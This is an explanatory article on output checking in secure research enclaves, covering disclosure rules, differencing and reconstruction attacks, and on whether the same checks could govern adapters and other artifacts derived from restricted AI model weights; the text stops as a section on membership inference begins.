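# Output checking in secure data enclaves, and whether it could govern what researchers derive from restricted model weights

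## Secure data enclaves, restricted model weights and the check before release

A secure enclave is a controlled computing environment in which approved researchers analyse confidential data that may not leave. Statistical offices, tax authorities and health services hold detailed records about people and firms. Much useful research needs the individual records, but the institutions cannot publish them because the law forbids it or because they promised confidentiality when they collected the data. An enclave lets researchers work with the records and take away only results. Enclaves are usually called research data centers in the United States and trusted research environments in Britain, while the term in European law is secure processing environments.

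An output is anything a researcher asks to take out of an enclave. Most outputs are tables, graphs and regression results, but program code, typed-up notes and trained models also count. Before an output leaves, someone reviews it for the risk that it reveals a fact about an identifiable person or firm. This review is called output checking, and the system holds each output at a technical point called the airlock until the review is over. Reviewers use statistical disclosure control, a body of methods for keeping published results from revealing such facts.

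Companies that develop AI have a similar problem. A model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, can be as sensitive as a tax file, and some research is impossible without them. A developer could let outside researchers use the weights inside an enclave. Someone would then have to decide which of the things they made from the weights could leave. Output checking has long been used for tables, but it is much less clear whether it could work for material derived from model weights.

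### Inside an enclave

The US system is easy to follow because its managers publish their instructions to researchers. The Census Bureau runs 37 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, according to the February 2026 count in its *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. Researchers first submit a proposal through a web portal that serves 16 federal statistical agencies and units, according to the Bureau's *Apply for Access to Restricted-Use Census Bureau Microdata*. Applicants who want to use the Bureau's own data must promise some benefit to its statistical programmes, and nobody is entitled to access.

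The Bureau then swears the researcher to confidentiality for life. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), a sworn researcher who discloses confidential information faces the same penalties as an employee: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

The records stay on servers in Bowie, Maryland, and the researcher works on them through a thin client, a stripped-down computer that can only show what the server sends and pass back keystrokes and mouse movements. There is no internet connection, so researchers can't download anything, and Bureau staff log and monitor all activity, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*. Outside data and code can come in only through the staff, who therefore control what enters the enclave as well as what leaves it. Some researchers may work from home on the same terms. The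 U.S. Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* requires that every dataset in the project be eligible, that newcomers start in a physical lab, and that an administrator inspect the home office by video at least once a year.

"Leaving" has a wide meaning here. Researchers may not take handwritten notes out of the lab or put an unreviewed figure into an email from memory. They may not even tell a colleague on the same project, outside the lab, whether an effect was positive. Merely revealing that a particular firm appears in the data is a disclosure.

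### The Five Safes

People who run enclaves mostly plan their controls with a framework called the Five Safes. Ritchie, Green and colleagues (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, put it as a set of questions, which run roughly as follows:

- Projects: why is someone doing this work, for whom, and what happens at the end?
- People: will those with access look after the data, and do they need training?
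- Setting: does the physical and technical environment limit misuse, accidental or deliberate?
- Data: is the level of detail right for the project?
- Outputs: does any risk remain in what the researcher publishes?

The Office for National Statistics applies the framework in its Secure Research Service, a large British enclave with 868 current projects in July 2026. It accredits the researchers, approves only projects with a public benefit, allows access only through secure technology in approved locations, and removes identifying details before anyone sees the data. Output checking comes last. Ritchie and colleagues design it only to catch honest mistakes, and rely on the "people" controls to keep out anyone who would cheat.

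Outputs carry the lowest risk to confidentiality of the Five Safes, according to SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), which came out of a British project to automate part of the checking. Ritchie and colleagues argue that good statistics and safe statistics usually coincide, because a researcher wants to describe a large group, and a figure that does this well tends to reveal little about any one member. There is no reason to assume that other kinds of output share this property, though the framework does allow for them. Five Safes' *Safe Outputs*, a web page for practitioners, has one question for access meant to produce statistics and another for access meant to produce data for onward transmission. The second question is whether the released data suit their next use, which is much harder to answer from inside the enclave.

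UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on volunteers, had most of these controls on its cloud platform, but nobody checked the files that researchers downloaded. It used to let approved researchers download data with the identifying details removed. In mid-2024 it moved almost all of them onto the platform, which was meant to stop them from downloading data on individual participants but still let them download their results. In April 2026 three listings offering participant data appeared on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) traced them to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. The lead researchers in two of the cases said that someone not registered on the project had exported the data through a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought any.

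UK Biobank closed the platform and promised not to reopen it without an output check. Its notice to users, *UKB-RAP*, set out a plan to let researchers back in stages from September 2026, at first with no downloads, then with a manual check of limited capacity, and by early 2027 with an automated one. Researchers therefore lost months of work, and participants lost some of their trust, because the check was missing.

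UK Biobank's investigators expect that with a check in place such an incident "should no longer be possible". That seems right for a plain table with one row per participant, which a reviewer would recognise on opening the file. But the people involved had modified the data before exporting it, and they were not making honest mistakes. A check built for honest mistakes would probably stop a careless export of this kind but might well miss a careful one.

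### One request, from memo to release

Suppose an economist at one of the US centers has estimated how a rise in the minimum wage affected restaurant closures, and wants one table of regression results for a paper. FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), the network's handbook, describes the steps her request goes through.

She first creates a dated folder in her project space, with two folders inside it. The first holds only the file she wants to receive. The second holds the material that justifies releasing it, including the programs that produced the results, supporting statistics, and a memo describing the results and the samples used. The statistics have to show that every estimate is based on enough firms and enough separate business locations, and that a few large firms do not dominate the sample. Some of the thresholds she must meet are confidential. She also runs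 a program that checks the rounding, because no published figure may have more than four significant digits.

The principal investigator of her project has to agree to the request. Then it goes to the center's administrator, who checks that the paperwork is complete, looks for risks in the output, and sends back anything badly documented. If the administrator approves, a disclosure avoidance officer at the Census Bureau reviews the request again. The officer's decision is usually final.

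The officer acts on authority delegated by the Disclosure Review Board, which sets the rules and decides the cases an officer cannot approve. The Board meets on Mondays, and papers are due by noon the preceding Wednesday. The economist would add a summary of the problem, a justification for releasing the results as they stand, and an explanation of any method that a statistician from another field might not know. Requests usually reach the Board because the samples are small, the volume of output is large, or the format or estimation method is unusual. A trained model would be unusual in both format and estimation method.

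When the request succeeds, staff email her the file with an approval number. She must include the number in her paper, in a disclaimer stating that the views are hers and not the Bureau's. The Bureau often requires researchers to add random noise to estimates for areas with small populations. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce banned added noise in the Bureau's own statistical products. Outside researchers who publish with the disclaimer may still add noise, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

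The 2024 procedures told researchers to allow at least eight weeks for this process, and the 2026 handbook lists six. A researcher who needs only the direction of her effects and whether they are statistically significant can get these in about a week. Program code also takes about a week, provided it contains no data. Reviewers apply that condition strictly. A line of code that selects incomes above 100,000 will usually pass, but one that selects incomes above 104,326 will not, because the second number looks as if it came from the confidential records.

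The Bureau considers more than the contents of each table. It refuses results outside the project it approved, even if they are harmless. It also counts output cumulatively for each sample, so the economist gains nothing by splitting a large request into several small ones.

British enclaves typically have two trained members of staff check each output instead of using this tiered review. At the Secure Research Service, two independent checkers must review every output by hand, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*. The wait is shorter, though SACRO reports that it can reach ten days at some facilities.

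### Weights, and what researchers make from them

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does well on its training data, and almost everything the model can do depends on them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it, including its safeguards, without the developer knowing, and nobody can take the copy back. Restricted weights are weights that approved researchers may use under conditions but may not pass on.

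A derived artifact is anything made by using restricted weights. The common kinds differ in how much of the original weights they contain.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on radiology reports so that it writes better reports. The simplest form of fine-tuning can adjust every weight, and it produces a complete new set, with most weights close to their old values.

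An adapter gets a similar effect with a much smaller file. The researcher leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added parameters that change the base model's behaviour. A language model's weights are arranged mostly in large grids, or matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. A common type of adapter uses W + BA in place of W, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The product BA is the same size as W, so adding it can change every entry. The adapter file stores only B and A, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many as W, and it does nothing useful without W.

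Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different size and design, and it may learn to do much of what the teacher does without copying any of the teacher's weights.

Generated data is whatever the model produces, such as answers, stories, program code and worked solutions. It looks more like an ordinary research output than the other artifacts do, because a reviewer can open the file and read it, but it can also be used for distillation, which trains another model to imitate the first.

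Suppose a laboratory has a strong language model whose weights it does not publish. It keeps the weights on its own servers and lets verified researchers work with them in a closed system that, much like the Census Bureau's, gives them a screen and keyboard but no way to download files. One researcher studies why the model gives wrong answers so confidently. She trains an adapter that successfully makes the model flag doubtful answers more often. She asks to take the adapter out of the system so that she can publish it with her paper and other approved researchers can test it. The adapter is a few tens of megabytes, while the model takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

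The laboratory can use much of the Five Safes framework unchanged. It can vet a researcher's project, check who she is, and secure the setting where she works. "Safe data" is harder to apply because a set of weights has no names to remove, though the laboratory could offer a smaller or older model where that would be enough. "Safe outputs" applies when the researcher asks to release an adapter through the airlock, where outputs are checked before they leave the enclave.

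The person who reviewed the economist's table knew to check whether a reader could learn something about a particular restaurant, and the supporting statistics were directly relevant to that risk. The researcher who trained the adapter could write an equally careful memo describing her training data, code and number of parameters, but this information might not show whether the adapter is safe to release. The laboratory may worry that the file reveals something about the weights, or that it would unlock an ability for someone who already has a copy of the model. The file may also contain traces of her training examples. What would a reviewer need to establish about the adapter before releasing it, and would they be able to?

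## What makes a statistical result disclosive

The Government Analysis Function's guidance for British government statisticians, *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), defines a disclosure as a person or organisation learning something new about somebody else from released data. If a woman spots her own salary in a graph, that is not normally a disclosure, because she has learned nothing new, but it is a disclosure if her neighbour can work out her salary from the graph.

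Whether a result is disclosive depends partly on what its readers already know. With data about people, statisticians usually imagine the reader as a journalist looking for a story, or a colleague who happens to recognise someone. With business data, they imagine a competitor that knows the industry well and can consult its own accounts.

Linehan and Dineen distinguish identity disclosure from attribute disclosure in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written for Ireland's statistical office. Identity disclosure means that a reader can tell who a figure refers to, as may happen when a table shows one death in a small town. If a table shows that everybody in a place commutes for four hours a day, the reader learns this about each resident without having to pick anyone out, which is attribute disclosure. Linehan and Dineen also distinguish exact from approximate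 disclosure. An estimate of a firm's turnover that is within a few percent may do as much damage as the true figure.

### Too few people or firms

The simplest test is a threshold, a minimum number of people or firms behind each figure. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) explains why the minimum has to be at least three. Suppose a sector consists of two companies and has a published turnover of £1,000,000. Company A knows that its own turnover was £400,000, so it can work out that its rival's was £600,000. If the sector had three companies and a published turnover of £1,200,000, Company A could work out that the other two had a combined turnover of £800,000, but not how much each contributed.

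Most enclaves set the minimum group size at 5 or 10. Ritchie and colleagues give two reasons: a higher minimum leaves a margin for error, and it makes it less likely that two published groups differ by exactly one person. They acknowledge that the choice between 5 and 10 is a matter of an organisation's preference. They also note that an average can reveal individual answers when a group is very small and the answers can take only a few values. If three people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5 and the published average is 4.67, the answers must have been 5, 5 and 4. For British business statistics, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 requires at least five returns behind any figure.

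*Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the European *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024), argues that raising the threshold above three normally makes little sense. The only reason it considers for a higher threshold is that several firms might pool what they know. If 99 of the 100 firms in a sector publish their accounts, anyone can subtract them from the total to find the last firm's figure, and no practical threshold would prevent that. This seems right about pooling, but enclaves mostly raise the threshold for other reasons, which the argument does not address.

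The checker also has to count separate contributors, so four doctors' surgeries run by one organisation count as one. In the US centers, researchers have to count separate people, households or firms even when the analysis compares counties, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023). The Bureau also normally requires them to report the average of at least 11 observations around a median or other percentile instead of its true value, because a true median is often some person's actual value.

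A low count is not necessarily disclosive. Griffiths and colleagues describe a 2011 dispute over British statistics on abortions after 24 weeks that included single-figure counts. The Department of Health refused to publish them because it thought readers could identify the women. The High Court ruled that it should publish them because the figures were anonymous and no longer personal data.

### One or two large contributors

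A total that covers many firms can still reveal one firm's value. If a region has 51 mining companies and one of them accounts for 99% of the turnover, the regional total is a very good estimate of that company's turnover. Statisticians call this dominance and have two common tests for it, which can give different answers.

Under a dominance rule, a total is unsafe to publish if its few largest contributors account for more than a set percentage of it. Suppose four firms contribute 700, 200, 60 and 40 to a total of 1,000. The top two contribute 900, or 90%, so the total fails a rule that caps their share at 85%.

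The p-percent rule starts from what the second-largest firm could work out, since it is the best-placed competitor. It subtracts its own 200 from the total and concludes that the largest firm contributed at most 800. The true figure is 700, so the estimate is too high by 100, or about 14%. The rule counts a total as unsafe if this error is less than p percent of the largest contribution. In symbols, with total X and largest contributions x₁ and x₂, the total is unsafe if

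X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

With p set at 10, the left side is 100 and the right side is 70, so the total passes.

Most of this disagreement comes from how strict the statisticians chose to be. *Magnitude tabular data* gives a formula for matching the rules, p = 100 × (100 − k)/k, where k is the largest percentage of the total that the top two may contribute. An 85% limit corresponds to a p of about 17.6, and our total fails both tests at those values. A p of 10 corresponds to a limit of 90.9%, and the total then passes both.

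The two rules can still disagree after their thresholds are matched. In one of the chapter's examples, firms with turnovers of 52,000 and 50,000 account for most of a total of 110,000. The second firm can subtract its own turnover from the total and estimate the first firm's at 60,000. That is 15% too high, so the total passes the p-percent rule with p set at 10. But the two firms together hold 92.7% of the total, which fails the dominance rule's matching limit of 90.9%. The dominance rule compares the remaining 8,000 with the whole total, while the p-percent rule compares it with the figure that needs protecting. The chapter recommends the p-percent rule for this reason, and it does fit the definition of disclosure better, because the largest firm cares how closely a rival can estimate its turnover.

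Statistical offices keep the values of p and k secret, because anyone who knew them could make a more precise estimate. Strict rules also destroy a lot of information. In European foreign trade statistics, only firms that have asked for protection receive it, because the ordinary rules would blank out a very large part of the tables and for a long time there were no serious complaints.

Ritchie and colleagues doubt that dominance matters much in research. To work out the largest firm's figure from a published total, the second-largest would have to know that it was second, and large competitors often know a good deal about each other anyway. They suggest that BP and Shell probably know far more about each other's business than either could infer from a total. Still, a checker cannot detect dominance from the total alone, so the researcher has to supply the largest contributions, or at least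 their combined share.

### Everyone in a group has the same characteristic

A result about a large group can still be disclosive if every member has the same attribute, a problem called class disclosure. If a report says that all the students in a survey had taken cannabis, a reader who knows that a particular student took part learns that he had taken it.

Ritchie and colleagues give an example with a table of education and income. Of 20 people with no qualifications, 8 are in the lowest quarter of earners, 12 are in the next quarter, and none are in the top two. The two zeros show that nobody in this group earns above the median, so hiding small counts would not be enough. The checker has to ask whether the shared characteristic is informative and whether a reader could know who belongs to the group. The table is disclosive only if both are true.

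Many zeros are harmless because anyone would expect them. Some are true by definition. A British table from 2002 showed that none of 2,624 workers aged 16 and 17 earned less than the minimum wage, which did not yet apply to that age group. Other zeros are unsurprising, such as the number of 16-year-olds with a university degree. A count of one there would be much more revealing, since newspapers tend to report on children who graduate from university.

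Maximum and minimum values raise the same problem. If the highest hourly wage in a dataset is £59.93, everyone in it earned that or less, and the figure probably belongs to one person. The US centers release a maximum or minimum only if at least 11 people or firms share it. A minimum that equals the legal minimum wage is usually harmless, but this is hard to detect automatically. Ritchie and colleagues therefore suggest that automatic checkers block all maximums and minimums unless the researcher asks for an exception, while a human checker can use judgement.

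### Comparing two results

Two results can each pass every test so far and still reveal a fact when someone compares them. This is called differencing. Ritchie and colleagues imagine a village of 16 people with mean earnings of £49,125. The researcher decides that the highest earner is an outlier, leaves that person out, and reports a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. Anyone can turn the means back into totals:

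- 16 × £49,125 = £786,000
- 15 × £32,400 = £486,000

The difference is £300,000, which is what the omitted person earned. Both groups are well above a threshold of 10. Rounding would hardly help either. If the researcher rounded both means to four significant digits, as the US centers require, the answer would be off by only £80. The mistake is easy to make because leaving out an outlier is normal in statistics.

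Tables with slightly different categories can have the same effect. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of one table with age groups 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and another with 0 to 5 and 6 to 10. Subtracting the count for ages 0 to 4 from the count for ages 0 to 5 gives the number of five-year-olds.

Subtraction can also reveal a hidden figure within a single table. Linehan and Dineen imagine a table of 500 very rich people in Ireland, of whom 499 are Irish and one is Ruritanian. If the statistical office hides only the one, readers can work it out from the 499 and the total, so the office has to hide another figure too. Merging categories until no small groups are left is usually better, and the Government Analysis Function tells statisticians to try this first. Similarly, the June 2026 order that banned added noise from the US Department of Commerce's statistics names coarsening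 as the preferred protection, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*. Coarsening includes rounding, merging small areas, and giving ranges instead of exact counts.

The U.S. Census Bureau systematically checks for differencing. If a researcher runs a regression on 1,270 observations and then on 750 of them, the other 520 are an "implicit sample", and she must supply the same supporting counts for them as for a group she had asked to publish. She doesn't have to do this if she requests different estimates for the two samples, since there would then be nothing to subtract. There is also no implicit sample if each group contains observations that the other lacks.

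It is unclear how often differencing causes problems in practice, and Ritchie and colleagues find very little evidence either way for research outputs. Statistical offices publish consistent tables from the same data year after year, which makes subtraction easy, but researchers select and clean their data in their own ways and rarely explain every step. The risk is therefore probably greatest between results from the same project. It also grows as more results are released, even when no two of them differ by a single person.

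### Regressions that are really tables

A regression estimates how an outcome, such as a person's wage, varies with explanatory variables, such as age and education, and produces a coefficient for each variable. A coefficient normally reveals nothing about any one person, but a badly designed regression can reveal information about someone.

A regression that predicts wages can reveal individual wages when it has almost as many coefficients as people. Its residual degrees of freedom are, roughly, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients, including the constant. With 12 people and 12 coefficients, there are none left, and the equation generally reproduces each person's wage exactly. Anyone who knew a person's age, education and other characteristics in the equation could use it to calculate their wage. Checkers commonly require at least 10 residual degrees of freedom so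 that the equation summarizes the group instead of reproducing individual wages.

A regression can also be equivalent to a table of averages. This happens when the model is saturated, meaning that all the explanatory variables are categories and the researcher includes every combination of them. Ritchie and colleagues take an example from an exam for output checkers, in which a regression explained wages by whether people were male, whether they were white, and the combination of the two. The constant was the average wage of non-white women, 11.12. Adding the coefficient for men gave the average for non-white men, 8.24. Adding the other coefficients in the same way gave 11.13 for white women and 8.14 for white men.

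The regression output was just four averages. If there had been only one non-white man in the data, 8.24 would have been his wage. The vast majority of candidates did not notice this. A checker should treat such a regression as a table of averages and ask how many people are in each group.

### Safe statistics and statbarns

Checking everything in this way would take a long time, and much of it would be pointless. The usual solution is to divide statistics into safe and unsafe ones. *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC* (Derrick, Green and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to the enclave the Office for National Statistics set up in 2003. The social scientists who ran it found that nearly all the existing guidance was about tables, while most of what their users produced was something else.

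A statistic is unsafe if a checker has to examine it each time, as with a count or an average. A safe statistic has no meaningful disclosure risk in any reasonable research use, so it needs at most a quick routine check. The label depends on the statistic's mathematical form, not on how sensitive the data are, so a count of people is unsafe even on a harmless subject, while a regression coefficient from medical records is safe.

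Derrick and colleagues consider a statistic safe if small numbers or extreme values don't make it risky, if no one could learn anything by comparing it with the same statistic calculated with one more observation, and if there is no other reasonable risk.

Regression coefficients pass output checks because each one depends on everyone's values for all the variables. An average is easy to reverse because it is a sum divided by a count. Adding one person to a regression can change all the coefficients, and an outsider would generally need detailed information about the other people to work out that person's wage from the change.

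A statistic classed as "safe" can still be disclosive. Ritchie and colleagues class the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are, as provisionally safe, but they also show that two standard deviations and one mean may be enough to work out an added person's value. On a strict reading, the standard deviation therefore fails the question about one more observation. They keep it in the safe class because they think researchers are very unlikely to publish that combination and readers are unlikely to exploit it. This is probably reasonable for honest research, but it depends on a judgement about behaviour as well as mathematics.

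US reviewers are more cautious about regressions. For each yes-or-no variable whose coefficient the researcher wants to publish, the Census Bureau asks how many people or firms have each value. If only a handful of firms are a "yes", the coefficient would reveal something about those firms in particular. The researcher doesn't have to provide counts for variables that are included in the regression but not reported. Ritchie and colleagues consider the risk too remote to worry about even when a category has a single member, because an outsider would need to know all of that member's other characteristics. The American approach seems easier to justify for firms than for people, since competitors may well know each other's size, age and location.

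Even so, the Bureau prefers models to tables, and tells researchers to keep tables to the minimum they need to describe their samples and compare them with the wider population. Its main worry is that a researcher's table may resemble an official one but lack the same protections, so that a reader could use it to undo the protections in the official table. When the tables are similar, the researcher should normally use the official figures or explain to the Disclosure Review Board why the new ones do no harm. Linehan and Dineen add a more general reason to prefer models, which is that it is hard to work backwards from the results of a complicated calculation to the confidential data.

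In 2023 the SACRO project took the sorting further with "statbarns", groups of statistics that share the same disclosure risks and remedies. The name comes from a farmer putting different animals in different buildings. A pie chart and a histogram belong with tables of counts, and a mean belongs with a total, because a reader who knows the size of the group can turn one into the other. Green, Ritchie and White (2024), in *The statbarn*, present the scheme as a basis for automatic checking, since a program needs rules for only a few groups. These are some of them, as Ritchie and colleagues describe them:

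| Statbarn | Class | Main risks | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Unsafe | Small groups, class disclosure, differencing | The number in each cell, including zeros |
| Means and totals | Unsafe | Small groups, dominance, differencing | Counts and the largest contributions |
| Maximum and minimum | Unsafe | Class disclosure, a single person's value | How many share the value, and whether it is expected |
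| Odds and risk ratios | Unsafe | A reader may reconstruct the counts behind them | The table of counts |
| Regression coefficients | Safe | Too few degrees of freedom, saturation | The number of observations and the list of variables |
| Mode (the most common value) | Safe | Everyone has the same value | Evidence that other values occur |

Grouping statistics into statbarns saves a lot of work. Ritchie and colleagues list 110 statistics, and 77 of them fall into two safe statbarns, one for regression and correlation coefficients and one for hypothesis tests.

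### Which fact, and about whom

These checks work because a trained person can tell which fact might leak and whom it concerns. In the village example, that fact is the highest earner's pay. In the four-firm example, it is the largest firm's turnover, and the checker also knows which competitor could best estimate it and what subtraction that competitor would do. She can then decide whether the risk is real and how to change the output, perhaps by merging two categories or dropping one of the means.

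To do this, the output checker usually needs only a few counts, the largest contributions and a list of variables, so she doesn't have to repeat the analysis or search the confidential records. The result alone is often not enough, as it wasn't for the candidates who missed the saturated regression. But the researcher can easily produce the additional numbers, and each one helps the checker test for a known way that a confidential fact can be disclosed.

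The method also depends on someone having worked out how each kind of statistic could reveal something. That work is incomplete even for ordinary research. Fourteen statbarns had names by July 2025, but only twelve had full descriptions, according to *Quantitative Data*, a web page for output checkers. The 2023 guide lacked an analysis for two groups: linked tables and cluster analysis, which groups people or firms with similar characteristics. Ritchie and colleagues tell checkers to treat both as unsafe until someone has done the basic work. They also suspect that the decision trees used in operational research need their own statbarn, but they exclude machine-learning decision trees from that suggestion.

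## How safe results add up to an unsafe set

The tests for small groups, dominance and shared characteristics apply to one result at a time. Differencing gets around them with just two results, and in practice a reader has many more. A project may release hundreds of figures over several years, other projects use the same records, and the statistical office publishes its own tables.

### Implicit samples

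Implicit samples, the groups left over when a reader subtracts one released sample from another, multiply quickly when a researcher divides her data in several ways. The U.S. Census Bureau gives its researchers an example with 100 firms. Suppose a researcher releases results for all 100, for the 48 that have employees, and for the 30 that are large. Subtraction gives two more groups: 52 firms without employees and 70 small firms. Many combinations fit these totals, so nobody can yet tell how many of the large firms have employees. She then releases results for the 27 large firms with employees, and the whole table follows:

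| | Large | Small | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With employees | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Without employees | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| All firms | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 27 large employers are a reasonably large group, but their release exposes the three large firms without employees. Those three only just meet the Bureau's minimum group size of three, and some tax data have higher minimums. If there had been 28 large employers, only two large firms would have been left without employees, which is too few.

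Changing a definition can have the same effect. Suppose a researcher runs the same wage regression twice, first counting everyone with some college education as educated and then only those with a degree. Someone could learn something about people who went to college but have no degree by comparing the two regressions. Small corrections are riskier. If a sample loses a few records between releases, those records become an implicit sample, and the Bureau may have to refuse results from the corrected version. It therefore tells researchers not to publish results on samples that may still change.

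Researchers have to look for implicit samples in their earlier requests, in other projects and in official publications. The Bureau concedes that they may not be able to know everything others have released from the same data, but it expects them at least to keep track of their own work.

### Counting the output

Since nobody can anticipate every combination, the US centers also limit how much output an officer can approve from each sample. The U.S. Census Bureau counts a coefficient and its standard error as one estimate. One of its example tables reports four regressions, each with four coefficients and a measure of fit. The table counts as 21 estimates: 16 coefficients, 4 measures of fit, and the number of observations, which counts only once because all four regressions use the same sample.

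A graph with 40 plotted points counts as 40 estimates. If a researcher recalculates her standard errors by another method, each new standard error counts as half an estimate. A confidence interval adds nothing to the count if readers could calculate it from figures already released, but a corrected version of an earlier estimate counts again. Statements that give only an effect's direction and statistical significance generally don't count, which is one reason reviewers encourage them.

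The project team keeps the total on a tracking sheet and updates it with every request, according to FSRDC. A request has to go to the Disclosure Review Board if it crosses either of two limits:

- The total number of estimates from the same sample, or from directly related samples, exceeds 5,000.
- The number of different people, households or firms in the main sample, divided by the total number of estimates from it, is less than 30.

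With a sample of 3,000 people, the second limit allows 100 estimates. A researcher could release four tables like the one above, for a total of 81 estimates, but a fifth would bring the total to 101. With a sample of more than 150,000, she would reach the limit of 5,000 first. A person followed for five years counts as one person unless the results are broken down by year.

The Board may still approve a request that crosses a limit, and an officer may refer one that is within both. The handbook gives the example of a request for 100 regression estimates on 500 people in a sample of 500,000. The ratio of people to estimates looks acceptable for the whole sample, but it is 5 to 1 for the smaller group.

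Counting results is a crude measure. A coefficient estimated from a million people uses as much of the allowance as the average of a small group, though it reveals far less about anyone. But a count is easy to keep, and there is a good mathematical reason to limit the number of results.

### Working back to the records

A database reconstruction attack uses published statistics to recover the individual records behind them. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2019) begins with a block of two residents whose published average age is 35. Using their own age, each resident can work out the other's. With more people, an attacker needs more statistics and has to search for every set of records that fits them all.

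Suppose a statistical office publishes these figures about the ages of six people on a block:

| Group | Count | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone | 6 | 25 | 27 |

The female residents' ages add up to 60. The middle one is 8, so the other two add up to 52, and the youngest is at most 8. In whole years, that leaves nine possibilities, from 0, 8 and 52 to 8, 8 and 44. The same reasoning leaves 31 possibilities for the male residents.

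The median age of all six residents determines the male residents' ages. It lies halfway between the third and fourth ages. The fourth must be 30, so the third is 24. The 24-year-old can't be female, because two of the female residents are 8 or younger and the other is at least 44. The male residents are therefore 24, 30 and 36.

Every figure in the table covers at least three people, and subtracting one figure from another never isolates a smaller group. The US centers would have refused the exact medians, but a checker who looked only at group sizes would have passed the whole table.

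Rounding the figures or adding some error makes this harder but doesn't always prevent it. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how much an attacker can recover from inexact answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof with a dataset in which each person has one secret yes-or-no value and the attacker already knows everything else. The attacker asks how many people in various groups have a "yes" and receives approximate answers.

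Suppose 100 people each have a yes-or-no secret, and an attacker asks how many people in every possible group have a "yes". Every answer is within 5 of the truth. The attacker then picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers. This list can be wrong about at most 20 people. If it were wrong about 21, at least 11 of the mistakes would go in the same direction, such as listing "no" for people whose secret is "yes". One of the questions was about exactly 11 of those people. The true count is 11, and the count on the attacker's list is 0. No answer is within 5 of both, so the attacker would have ruled the list out.

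There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups of 100 people, so nobody could carry out this attack. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical because it needs only about as many random questions as there are people, or a modest multiple of that. A standard optimisation method called linear programming then finds the secrets. But the answers have to be more accurate, with errors well below the square root of the number of people, or well below 100 for 10,000 people. A later paper, *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018), reports simulations of this kind of attack in which a personal laptop solved every such problem in less than four seconds.

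Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary of these results: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." An enclave can therefore release less accurate answers or fewer of them. The 30-to-1 ratio limits the number, and a rough calculation suggests that this stops an attacker from recovering the whole dataset when each person has one yes-or-no secret. The secrets of 3,000 people amount to 3,000 bits. A count between 0 and 3,000 carries fewer than 12 bits, so the 100 counts the ratio allows carry fewer than 1,200. An attacker who knew nothing else about the secrets could not work out most of them. But 100 counts are more than enough to reveal a few people's secrets, and the ratio does not specifically protect those people.

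### The 2010 census

The Census Bureau tried reconstruction on its own 2010 tables, which it had protected by swapping some households' records between areas before counting. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes the experiment's four steps. The Bureau's researchers turned the published tables for each block into a set of constraints, then used software to find records that satisfied them. These records had no names, so the researchers matched them with an outside file that included names. Finally, they read off from the matched records the characteristics that the outside file lacked.

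In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, John Abowd and colleagues reconstructed each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity from only 34 published tables. With age grouped into 38 ranges, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records differed from the confidential ones in at least one of these five attributes. An attacker could verify from published data alone that every record was correct in 70% of blocks, which were home to 97 million people. In these blocks, an attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race or ethnicity of 3.4 million people who did not share their block's most common one.

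Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, had criticised earlier results from the experiment. The Bureau's researchers had said that, with an accurate outside file, they could reidentify 179 million people, or about 58% of the population. Muralidhar argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each one attaches different names to the records. A claim to have identified someone means little unless the reconstruction is unique or most reconstructions agree on which name belongs to which record. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) similarly points out that Dinur and Nissim's theory does not imply that every database has a unique reconstruction.

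Both sides are right about some people. In the block of six, an attacker who picked one of the nine possibilities for the female residents would probably be wrong, but could be certain of the male residents' ages. The 70% figure seems a good answer to Muralidhar's objection for the blocks it covers, because an attacker can verify a reconstruction from the tables only if no other set of records fits them. The objection still applies to the remaining 30%. The experiment reconstructed only basic characteristics, so the harm to most people would be small. The important finding for an output checker is that tables about groups can be equivalent to a file of individual records, which no enclave would knowingly release.

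### Finding one person in a pool

An attacker who can't reconstruct a dataset may still be able to tell whether a particular person is in it. This is called membership inference, and it can be harmful by itself if everyone in the dataset has the same illness.

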